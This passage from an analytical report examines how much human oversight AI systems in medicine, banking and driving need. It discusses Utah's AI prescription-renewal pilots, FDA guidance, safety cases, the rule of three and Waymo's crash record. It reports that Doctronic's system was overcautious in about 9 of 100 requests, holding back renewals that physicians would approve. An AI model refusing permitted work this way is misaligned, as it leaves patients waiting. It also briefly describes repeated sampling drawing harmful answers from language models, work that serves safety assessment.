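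Still, distrust of the score doesn't establish that a reviewer helps. A reviewer who catches half of all errors lowers an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, still 125 times the break-even rate in this example. If the worry is that the system might be that dangerous, the organisation may need to keep it out of the role altogether. If the worry is only a lack of evidence, more testing and a longer record would eventually remove it. This reason alone therefore supports letting severity set the level of oversight whatever the score so far, but not whatever the score might be after further testing.

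### Harm that nobody can undo

A better score makes fatal errors less frequent, but each death is still irreversible, unlike a wrong charge that a bank can refund. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) use this distinction to define risk tiers for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The top tier is for irreversible harm and includes healthcare, critical infrastructure and legal systems. The next is for serious but recoverable harm, such as an agent's errors in managing a financial account. The tiers are the researchers' own judgment.

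When a harm can't be reversed, there is a strong argument for putting any human check before the system's decision takes effect. An auditor who reads last week's logs can correct a wrong invoice but can't protect a patient who has already taken the wrong drug.

This view is weaker as an argument for checking everything in a dangerous field, because a category like healthcare is too broad. For IDx-DR, repeat screening after 12 months made most misses recoverable, which a higher score could not do. An independent backup on an aircraft works the same way.

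The harder objection is that checking takes time, and delay can also kill. Annex III includes systems that classify emergency calls and dispatch ambulances. To use invented figures, suppose one such system gives the wrong priority to 1 in 1,000 life-threatening calls, and a dispatcher who reviews each decision first catches half of these errors. Over 2,000 such calls, the review saves at most one life. If it delays each response by a minute, and that delay kills one caller in 200, it also causes ten deaths. Even someone who refuses to weigh lives against money has to make this comparison, because people can die with or without the review.

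One reply is that an organisation bears more responsibility for deaths its system causes than for deaths it fails to prevent. That distinction matters to many people, but it is hard to apply here. Most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in medical advice were omissions, so the system's own errors are often failures to prevent harm. An organisation that chose a slow review would also have caused the delay.

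A more practical reply is to design oversight that causes no delay. The ambulance can leave at once while a dispatcher reads the call and changes the priority if needed. Article 14 allows this because it requires the ability to intervene, not prior approval. When a decision can wait an hour without harm, as most prescription renewals can, the objection about delay is much weaker and a check in advance is easier to defend.

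### A human decision and an accountable person

The remaining reason is that some decisions should not be left to a machine even if it would get them right. Reuben Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops*, links this to individual justice, the idea that each case deserves a decision on its own merits. A statistical model treats an applicant like earlier people with similar data. A human can notice that the gap in someone's employment record was a year spent caring for a dying parent and decide that it shouldn't count. Higher accuracy doesn't meet this demand, because a more accurate model still treats each applicant like earlier people with similar data.

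The argument is strongest for sentencing, asylum or the withdrawal of benefits, where the person has a claim to be heard and the outcome depends partly on judgments about fairness. It is much weaker for reading a retinal photograph, because whether the retina is damaged is a question of fact, and most patients would presumably care more about getting the right answer than about whether a human gave it. The AI Act and the GDPR protect both people's rights and their safety, which helps explain why they cover hiring and credit as well as things that can physically hurt someone.

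Mandatory review can also fail to give people a hearing, for example when an official approves 200 refusals a day without reading them. EU data protection authorities tried to rule this out in 2018 guidance, which says that a token gesture doesn't count as review and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a related problem in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, so Article 22 still applies when a loan officer merely follows the score. These rules define a real review, but enforcing them requires evidence of how reviewers behave, which is harder to get than proof that they signed off.

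The demand for an accountable person is a separate claim. If a system harms someone, the victim should be able to find a person or organisation that must explain what happened and make amends. A reviewer's signature can seem to meet this need while making matters worse. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how a human can be blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. A doctor who must approve a renewal every 20 seconds has little control and could be blamed in this way.

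Accountability doesn't require anyone to check each output, though. IDx-DR's manufacturer accepts liability by contract, which gives an injured patient someone to hold responsible and gives the company a reason to keep errors rare.

The right to a human decision doesn't always require a check in advance either. For a refused loan, a prompt and genuine review on request may be enough, because the bank can still grant the loan, but a person facing deportation needs the human decision before they are deported.

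## The view that less oversight must be earned with evidence matched to severity

People who take the third position agree that a good average score can hide a dangerous error, but they don't think severity should permanently rule out lighter oversight. They think it should determine how much evidence, and what kind, an organisation needs before it reduces oversight. A company that wants software to file invoices without human review might need only a few weeks of its own records. A company that wants software to renew blood thinner prescriptions without human review should have to show results from many real patients on those drugs, judged by people with no stake in the outcome.

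Oversight would also shrink in stages. While doctors still approve every output, their corrections show which errors would otherwise have reached patients. The organisation can use that evidence to decide whether to reduce checking, and can return to the earlier stage if a later one goes badly.

### The FDA's framework for AI in drug submissions

The FDA applies this idea to companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. In January 2025 it published a draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, which asks a company to:

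1. state the question that the model will help to answer;
2. define the context of use, meaning what the model will do and what other evidence will bear on the question;
3. assess the model risk;
4. plan how to show that the model's output is credible for that use;
5. carry out the plan;
6. document the results and any departures from the plan;
7. decide whether the model is adequate for that use.

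Model risk combines model influence, which is how much the model's output counts relative to other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how bad a wrong decision would be. The company assesses both before it tests the model, so accuracy plays no part in the rating. A higher rating means stricter performance criteria and more detail for the FDA about the data and the tests. A strong score therefore can't turn a high-risk use into a low-risk one, though it can help the company meet the higher standard of proof.

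In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, so participants in earlier trials stayed in hospital for monitoring after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants, who could go home instead. The model's output alone would determine who goes home, so its influence is high. A participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from treatment, so the consequence of an error is also high. Together, these make the model risk high.

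In the other example, a factory fills vials with an injectable drug, and a model checks the fill level in images of every vial. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the factory also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch before release, so the model's influence is low and the overall risk is medium.

A second check lowers the rating in the factory, and it could do the same in the drug trial. If a doctor assessed each participant independently and could overrule the model, less would depend on the model being right. When an organisation removes a check, the system and the possible harm stay the same, but the model's influence increases, so the evidence that justified using it under supervision may be too weak to justify using it alone.

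The FDA also sets out what a company can do when results don't show that a model is credible enough for its role. The company can add other evidence to reduce reliance on the model, test more rigorously or add training data, put controls around the model, or change the modelling approach. If none of that works, it has to revise the use or give it up. This is a sensible way to handle a borderline result because it gives the company options between trusting the model fully and discarding it.

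The FDA gives no formula for combining influence with consequence and sets no pass marks. A company and a reviewer could reasonably disagree about whether a use is medium or high risk, which is partly why the FDA encourages companies to discuss the rating with the agency early.

### Bank models and safety cases

Banks have worked under a similar principle for longer. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervise US banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7 on the models banks use for tasks such as approving loans and estimating losses. The agencies told banks to validate a model more rigorously when more depended on it. Validation included checking that the model's design made sense, monitoring it in use and comparing its predictions with what later happened. The agencies also asked for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who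 understand the model, have no stake in it and have enough authority to get it changed.

Regulators replaced SR 11-7 in 2026 with guidance that still ties the amount of scrutiny to how heavily a bank relies on a model and for what purpose. They excluded generative AI and AI agents on the grounds that these are new and changing quickly, so banks have the least specific guidance for these systems, even though they also understand their failures least.

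In other dangerous industries, operators write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. The author starts with a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims that would together make it true, and gives evidence for each. For an AI system that renews prescriptions without a doctor's approval, the main claim might be that its renewals harm patients no more often than ordinary renewals do. That would follow if:

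- the list of eligible drugs leaves out those that could quickly do serious harm;
- the system finds out about changes in a patient's health that make a renewal unsafe;
- given that information, it decides as well as a doctor would;
- it hands difficult cases to a doctor;
- someone would notice if patients were coming to harm, and would stop the system in time.

Laying out the argument this way makes it harder to treat one impressive number as evidence for the whole. A high rate of agreement with doctors supports the claim about decisions, but it is almost no evidence that the system has a patient's latest blood test results.

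A safety case can also end up justifying what its authors already believe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe. An independent critic is therefore as important for a safety case as in a bank.

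### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah's AI pilots come closest to putting the staged approach into practice for individual medical decisions. For an initial period of up to 12 months, the state agrees not to enforce certain licensing rules against one company for one task. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that "the evidence we require rises with the risk" and that a company that misses a benchmark doesn't advance.

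The first agreement, with Doctronic, dates from October 2025. A patient proves their identity and photographs the label of a current medicine. Doctronic's system checks the details against Surescripts, an electronic record of prescriptions, and asks the patient about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent changes in health. It then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose.

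Doctronic's main evidence, the 99.2% agreement on treatment plans, came from urgent care, where a clinician has to work out what is wrong with someone who feels ill. Renewing a prescription instead requires judging whether a drug still suits someone who may feel well while, for example, their kidneys are getting worse. Doctronic's two founders also co-wrote the study.

The 99.2% is less impressive next to the study's other results. Doctronic's *AI Doctor Achieves 99% Treatment Plan Consistency with Clinicians in Real-World Test* reports that the system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of the 500 cases and differed in 97. Only four treatment plans failed to match, so at least 93 plans counted as consistent even though the leading diagnoses differed. Many minor illnesses call for the same treatment, but the measure may also have been too loose to detect differences that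 matter.

After agreements with Doctronic and Legion, Utah made one with Nolla Health, whose app diagnoses acne from facial photographs and prescribes creams and gels. In all three pilots, physicians approve everything at first.

| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewing about 190 common drugs | Renewing psychiatric maintenance drugs | Starting and renewing acne creams and gels |
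| Physicians approve each prescription first | 250 patients at first; now 250 prescriptions per medication group | 250 requests | 100 patients, with two physicians reviewing |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the signed agreement | Above 98% | At least 95%, and no missed "hard stops" |
| Physicians review every prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests, with agreement above 99% | Next 400 patients, reviewed weekly |
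| Later review | 5–10% each month | Monthly random sample | At least 10% each month |

Nolla's patient numbers come from HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), which mentions only one reviewing physician in the first stage. The state requires two, and so does the agreement, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

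The pass marks only partly follow severity. Legion's are higher than Nolla's, which makes sense because a mistake with an antidepressant can do more harm than a cream that irritates the skin. But Doctronic's pilot has the least specific requirement on paper, even though it covers some of the most dangerous drugs, including blood thinners. Its written agreement lists physician agreement as a benchmark but sets no minimum level.

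Nolla's second condition deals with severity more directly. A hard stop is a fact about the patient, such as pregnancy, that should make the system refuse to prescribe and hand the case to a physician. Missing one hard stop blocks the company from advancing, even if agreement is 99%, so many easy cases can't make up for one dangerous prescription. But how demanding the condition is depends on the cases that test it. If only two pregnant women apply during the first stage, catching both is little evidence that the system reliably catches pregnancy.

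The state later made Doctronic's first gate harder to pass. Originally, the system could advance after 250 cases in total, an average of 1.3 for each of about 190 drugs, so it might have advanced without handling a request for some of the riskiest ones. Now each medication group advances separately, and only after 250 prescriptions in that group and the state's approval.

This is much closer to matching evidence to severity, but much depends on how the state groups the drugs. Doctronic's drug list puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban, a much stronger blood thinner. If the groups follow those classes, apixaban could qualify for autonomy on the basis of aspirin renewals. Even 250 cases of one drug are too few to show that a rare, severe error won't happen.

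The state can also reverse a step. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires Nolla and Expect Fitness, which offers pelvic-floor physical therapy, to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours. The system then loses its autonomy, and physicians go back to reviewing everything.

### Doctronic's first five months

In May 2026 Utah published results from the first five months of the Doctronic pilot. Fierce Healthcare reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Combining those figures with the rates of agreement gives roughly the following breakdown for every 100 requests.

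| | System recommended renewal | System passed the request on |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing physician agreed | 66 | 19 |
| Reviewing physician disagreed | 6 | 9 |
| Total | 72 | 28 |

The physicians thus agreed with the system in about 85 of 100 cases. The 91% that Utah published covers only the recommended renewals. This group matters more for safety because these prescriptions would go straight to a pharmacy in a later phase. The second review, which produced the 97%, could only raise the rate because it covered only disputed cases.

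Most of the disagreement came from the 9 cases in which physicians found the system overly cautious. TechTarget quotes the state's data sheet as calling overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. That would help patients who now wait unnecessarily, but the system would also approve cases it had found doubtful, and the 91% agreement rate was measured without them. The company should have to demonstrate that rate again after such a change.

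The physicians who reviewed the cases work for Doctronic, which needs high agreement to advance. That doesn't mean they were biased, and they questioned about one in 11 recommended renewals. But bank regulators would be unlikely to consider their review effective challenge, so the state's independent review matters.

About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents. This is reassuring about the pilot, but it is much weaker evidence about the system alone, because a physician approved every renewal and could have stopped a dangerous one. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, although the state judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

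### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for Utah to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board objected that the state had told members about the pilot only after it was live. It also argued that each refill requires a clinical reassessment, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated or poorly suited treatment for months or years.

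The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. These safeguards are a good reason not to stop the first phase, but they don't address the board's worry about later phases, when a patient could receive a drug before any doctor has looked at the request.

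The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), published two weeks later, answers that worry better by comparing the system with ordinary practice instead of ideal practice. Doctors covering for a colleague often work through a queue of refill requests without examining each patient's recent tests. Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. By one estimate, 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and for some of them the realistic alternative to an AI renewal may be running out of medicine.

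The same memorandum concedes that the comparison is incomplete. A pharmacist may know the customer, and an emergency doctor can examine the patient, but Doctronic's system has only the prescription record and what the patient types. It may have no information about a recent blood test, a new diagnosis or a hospital doctor's decision to stop the drug. Such information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers.

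Officials considered requiring access to the patient's health record but recommended only that Doctronic encourage it, to avoid excluding people without a regular doctor. They reasoned that Doctronic's drug list already left out the medicines for which the record matters most. That is only partly true, because the list includes the diabetes drug metformin, which the memorandum itself gives as an example of a medicine for which kidney tests are relevant.

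The officials proposed much stricter conditions for some riskier drugs. Before each renewal of apixaban, for example, the system would ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke-like emergency, new painkillers and planned surgery, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The first renewal would last 30 days, and the patient would need current laboratory results on file and a physician visit after about 90 days. Like the FDA's conditions for IDx-DR, these limit both how often the system makes an error and how long one can go unnoticed.

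The officials also found that Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. They proposed removing the denial and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. Liability would give Doctronic the same reason that IDx-DR's manufacturer has to keep errors rare.

The dispute has changed how Utah runs the pilots. The state set up a working group with the board and removed two drugs from Doctronic's list: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a headache medicine. Nolla met the board before its launch in October 2026, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the review of its prescriptions. The state now wants outside evaluators to vet new proposals. Doctronic's first 12-month term ended in October 2026, and such agreements do not renew automatically.

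### What agreement with physicians measures

An agreement rate shows how often a physician reviewing a case would have made the same decision as the system. It is useful because if the system regularly renewed drugs despite obvious side effects, physicians would object and the rate would fall. It is also available within days, whereas the harm from a poorly chosen drug may take months to appear.

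But the physician and the system can make the same mistake. Utah's 97% refers to whether a renewal was appropriate given the information the system had gathered. Suppose a patient on metformin has failing kidneys and doesn't know it. The system asks about symptoms, the patient reports none, and both the system and the physician approve the renewal. The case counts as agreement. When reviewers objected to a recommended renewal, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results, which suggests that missing information is a problem in practice.

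Disagreement among physicians also complicates a very high pass mark. If two careful physicians agree in only 91% of cases, a system that decides as well as either of them would also score about 91%. It could reach 98% if the cases were easier, as Legion's narrower list of drugs may make them. It could also reach 98% because reviewers who can see its recommendation tend to go along with it. We therefore can't tell from the rate alone whether the system is better or the reviewers are more compliant.

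Like accuracy, an agreement rate is a poor measure of severity. At 98% agreement in 250 cases, the five disagreements might all be about routine blood tests, or one might be about a blood thinner for a patient with internal bleeding. Doctronic grades each disagreement by medical risk, which helps as long as someone outside the company checks the grades.

The American College of Physicians wrote to the medical board in June 2026 that agreement rates alone do not show that the system is safe for independent use. It wants independent, peer-reviewed studies of whether the system misses important problems, contributes to medication errors, wrongly approves or denies refills, or serves some groups of patients worse than others. This list seems about right for blood thinners, but it is demanding for a $4 renewal, and if Utah applied all of it to Nolla's acne creams, the cost might outweigh any harm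 prevented.

Several of these questions require following patients after the renewal. Under the agreement, Doctronic must report any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". But a patient who bleeds and goes to the nearest hospital may never mention Doctronic, so the company could in good faith report no harm. The state could look for such cases by comparing rates of hospital visits, missed doses and overdue tests between Doctronic's patients and similar patients who renewed in the usual way.

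That comparison would also count the harm from renewals that never happen. Utah's memorandum cites an estimate that about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States are associated with not taking medicines as prescribed. An agreement rate can't show whether Doctronic prevents any of these deaths. At three months the state had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases, when physicians would already be checking less.

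## How much testing it takes to show that a severe failure is rare

All three views depend on knowing how often a system makes a severe error. A few hundred test cases will contain several examples of a common error, enough for a usable estimate, but will probably contain none of a rare one. Someone then has to decide how much a test with no severe errors proves.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system makes a severe error in a fraction p of cases, and the cases are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't change the chance of an error in another. The chance of no severe error is 1 − p in one case and (1 − p)ⁿ in n cases. If the error rate is 1%, the system has a 37% chance of handling 100 cases without a severe error, so a clean run of 100 is weak evidence that the true rate is below 1%.

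By convention, statisticians treat an error rate as implausible if it would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The limit is the value of p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p, the 95% upper bound on the error rate after n clean cases, is about 3/n (the rule of three).

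| Cases without a severe error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Why this number matters |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | Legion's first phase in Utah |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | Legion's first two phases together |
| 7,500 | 1 in 2,500 | Break-even rate if an error does $100,000 of harm |
| 750,000 | 1 in 250,000 | Break-even rate if an error does $10 million of harm |

The upper bound can be far higher than the actual error rate, so it is not an estimate of that rate. A system that fails once in 10,000 cases will probably have no failures in 250 cases, and its upper bound will then be 1.2%, the same as for a perfect system.

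A single failure raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n, and a second raises it to about 6.3/n. An organisation that found one severe error would need about 11,900 cases, instead of 7,500, to rule out a rate above 1 in 2,500. These figures assume that reviewers notice every severe error. If reviewers catch only half, the bound when they find no errors is 6/n, so the organisation needs twice as many cases.

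### What Utah's gates let through

Legion's system for renewing psychiatric prescriptions passes Utah's two gates if physicians disagree with it on at most four of 250 requests and then on at most nine of 1,000. The binomial distribution gives the chance of passing each gate for any long-run rate of disagreement.

| True disagreement rate | Passes the first gate | Passes the second gate |
|---|---|---|
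| 0.5% | 99% | 97% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% |
| 2% | 44% | 0.5% |
| 3% | 13% | Almost never |

The first gate doesn't reliably stop systems that fall short of the "above 98%" standard. A system with a true disagreement rate of 2% passes almost half the time, and one with a rate of 3% passes about one time in eight. The second gate is much better at stopping such systems. But in the second phase physicians review renewals only afterwards, so up to 1,000 prescriptions may already have reached the pharmacy by the time the state has the more reliable result.

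A disagreement rate also doesn't measure how often severe harm occurs. If one disagreement in 20 concerns a dangerous prescription, a system with 2% disagreement makes a dangerous error in 1 of every 1,000 cases. It has a 78% chance of making no dangerous errors in 250 cases, and a 29% chance of making none in all 1,250. To draw conclusions about severe errors, the state has to count them separately and apply the rule of three to that count.

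A large sample may still include few relevant cases. The Utah Department of Commerce says Legion's system must hand a patient to a human clinician if it detects suicidality, mania or pregnancy, among other things. If 1 request in 100 came from a suicidal patient, the first 1,250 requests would include about 12 such patients. A system that caught all 12 might still miss as many as 22% of suicidal patients in the long run. To show that it misses fewer than 1%, Legion would need about 300 suicidal patients, which would take about 30,000 requests. The company could write test cases instead of waiting for real patients, but people acting them out may describe their symptoms more clearly than patients do.

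Evidence accumulates more slowly once physicians check only a sample. Doctronic's agreement sets a minimum audit rate of 5%. If its system handled 1,000 renewals a month, an audit at that rate would cover 50 of them, and collecting 7,500 audited cases would take 12.5 years.

### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers faced this problem long before anyone used AI to renew prescriptions. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. Such software runs for an average of 10 billion hours between failures, so a tester running one copy would expect to wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the expected wait would still be about 114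 years.

Finding and fixing bugs doesn't shorten the testing time enough. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which a program's failure probability fell from 98% per input after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Engineers also can't avoid the problem by writing several versions of the program and taking a vote among their outputs. The benefit depends on the versions failing independently, and showing that two versions almost never fail together takes as much testing as showing that one version almost never fails.

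Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. If all we know about a system is that it has run for a certain time without failing, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without a failure. By that reasoning, even 1,250 renewals without a severe error would leave about a 50% chance of at least one in the next 1,250. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability that people can claim on scientific grounds "relatively modest".

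These results apply most strongly to systems such as flight controls, which process new data many times a second. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that testing is more feasible for software that makes decisions rarely but runs quickly. If a system makes one decision a day and a tester can run ten a second, the test takes 1.3 years instead of a million. Many AI systems that assess patients or loan applicants are closer to this case. A computer could run 750,000 stored cases in a day, but someone would still have to know the right answer to each one. Having experts review them all at $20 per case would cost $15 million.

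### The miles needed to prove a self-driving car safe

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published a similar calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. They asked how far a fleet would have to drive to show, with 95% confidence, that its rates of death and injury were no higher than the US averages of 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

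| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if no such failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Rate below that of human drivers, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

The 275 million miles come from the rule of three, which here means dividing 3 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The figure in the second row is much larger because a fleet only slightly better than human drivers will also have deaths, and it takes many of them to distinguish the two rates. That figure also allows for a 20% chance that the test fails to detect the improvement. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion.

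Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove safety by test-driving before release, and recommended pilot programmes and rules that change as evidence comes in. This approach is close to the third view of oversight.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, has since collected a very large amount of evidence, mostly by running a taxi service. By the end of June 2026, according to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company publishes its crash rates beside those of human drivers in the same areas. Its figures imply roughly these totals:

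| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

(The intervals use the exact Poisson method, a standard way to handle counts of rare events, and treat the human rate as known.)

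Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, using the reports it must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. It takes the human crash rates from police records for the counties where it operates, excluding freeways, and adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injuries overall to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police, but it doesn't do this for serious injuries.

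The comparison doesn't show that Waymo's cars are better than a careful, sober driver, because human drivers as a group include drunk and distracted ones. Waymo also chose the method, although the crash data are public and outsiders can repeat the analysis. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) did its own analysis, sorting crashes by whether a driver would normally report them to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* counts 64 crashes that a driver would normally report in about 50 million driverless miles.

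This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are in fewer injury crashes than human drivers would be on the same streets. The improvement is far larger than the 20% in RAND's example, which makes it easier to detect. But most of the evidence came after Waymo had removed the human driver, so it could not have justified that decision at the time.

Data on the worst outcomes are still limited. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, where its cars have driven 8.6 million miles without one. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.22. For deaths, Waymo says it has too few miles to make a statistical comparison. Its total is just short of the 275 million miles in RAND's estimate, and that distance would be enough only if no one had died.

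### School buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop when a school bus is letting children on or off, but Waymo's cars sometimes drove past. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that by late January 2026 school districts had recorded 23 violations in Austin and nine in Atlanta. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

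Waymo updated the software and announced a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025, but the violations continued. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the regulator found that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished updating the cars. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

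The crash figures could not have revealed this problem, because passing a bus without hitting anyone isn't a crash. The failure was also fairly rare. Waymo's safety chief said that its cars met thousands of school buses a week. At 2,000 a week, they would have met about 40,000 in 20 weeks of school, and the 32 known violations would be fewer than 1 per 1,000 encounters. The true rate may be higher, since the violations come from two cities and the encounters from the whole country. A failure that happens once in 1,000 encounters would probably not appear in a test with 250 buses, but a large fleet would repeat it almost every week.

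The human backup failed in at least one case. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes a car that stopped for a bus in Austin and asked a remote worker whether the bus's signals were active. The worker answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed that bus, so human drivers are not a perfect standard either. But Waymo would have been more likely to find the problem by testing and counting encounters with school buses separately than by looking at crashes per mile.

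### When the arithmetic fails

The rule of three assumes that each test case adds new information. Suppose Utah's 1,250 renewals consisted of 50 kinds of request, with 25 nearly identical cases of each, and the system got either all 25 cases of a kind right or all 25 wrong. Only 50 of the tests would then be independent, and the upper bound would be about 6% instead of 0.24%. Real cases are rarely that similar, but patients who take the same drug and answer the same questions have a lot in common.

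Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied how dependence between tests affects safety claims about nuclear plants and self-driving cars. They found that assuming independence is sometimes cautious enough, but that in other scenarios a record with no failures should give less confidence than one with a few. One plausible explanation is that a very long run without failures may indicate that the tests were too alike.

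Updates are another problem, because a changed system may have new faults. Strictly speaking, the count should start again at zero after each update. If a system handled 1,000 cases a month and its developer updated it every three months, no version would reach 7,500 cases. Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases, arguing that splitting them up would leave too little data for each. The combined total is a reasonable basis for judging whether the service as a whole has reduced injuries, but it is weaker evidence about the version now on the road. Even an update meant to fix a known fault can leave it in place, as the school-bus repair did.

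The arithmetic also fails when someone is trying to cause an error. A patient who wants a drug can rephrase a request until the system approves it. If a language model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, a person who asks 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested how asking the same question repeatedly affects the chance of a harmful answer. They gave small open models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around the models' safety training. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when asked once. After 10,000 answers per request, Llama had answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once, and Qwen 64%. The single-answer score did not show the size of the risk or the difference between the models. Even innocent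 rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

### Adding evidence from before the test

The rule of three uses only the test results, but assessors usually also know something about how the developers built the system or how similar systems have performed. Bayesian methods combine this prior evidence with the test results. If an assessor's initial view is too optimistic, the final estimate will be too.

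Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to limit this. The assessor states only beliefs that the evidence supports, then derives the most pessimistic conclusion compatible with them. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains that the purpose is to prevent dangerously optimistic claims.

Suppose a clinic wants to be 95% confident that a system makes severe errors in no more than 1 in 2,500 cases. Before the test, an assessor has some confidence that the rate is far lower, at most 1 in 250,000, but doesn't know how likely the other possible rates are. The most pessimistic assumption is that if the system is not that good, its error rate is just above 1 in 2,500. That rate is unacceptable, but it is the hardest of the unacceptable rates to detect. Bayes' rule then gives the number of clean cases the clinic needs:

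| Confidence before the test that the rate is at most 1 in 250,000 | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 13,000 |
| 50% | About 7,400 |
| 90% | About 1,900 |

Good prior evidence can therefore reduce the test to about a quarter of the 7,500 cases that the rule of three requires, while a sceptical assessor needs more than 7,500. But it takes a lot of evidence to justify 90% confidence that severe errors are so rare. An aircraft engineer might get that confidence from detailed code reviews and a long history of similar software, but it is much harder to see where anyone would get it for a new language model. Salako and Zhao also found that, when tests may be dependent, favourable results can eventually make an assessor who starts with too little confidence even less confident that the system is reliable enough.

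The calculation can also go wrong if the data don't distinguish between kinds of failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a self-driving car's safety monitor, which can fail by intervening needlessly or by letting the car do something dangerous. In its example, 50,000 decisions include two failures of each kind. If the log records only four failures in total, the assessor may reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion, even when trying to be cautious about the missing detail. Utah's agreement rates have the same weakness whenever they combine overcautious decisions with dangerous ones.

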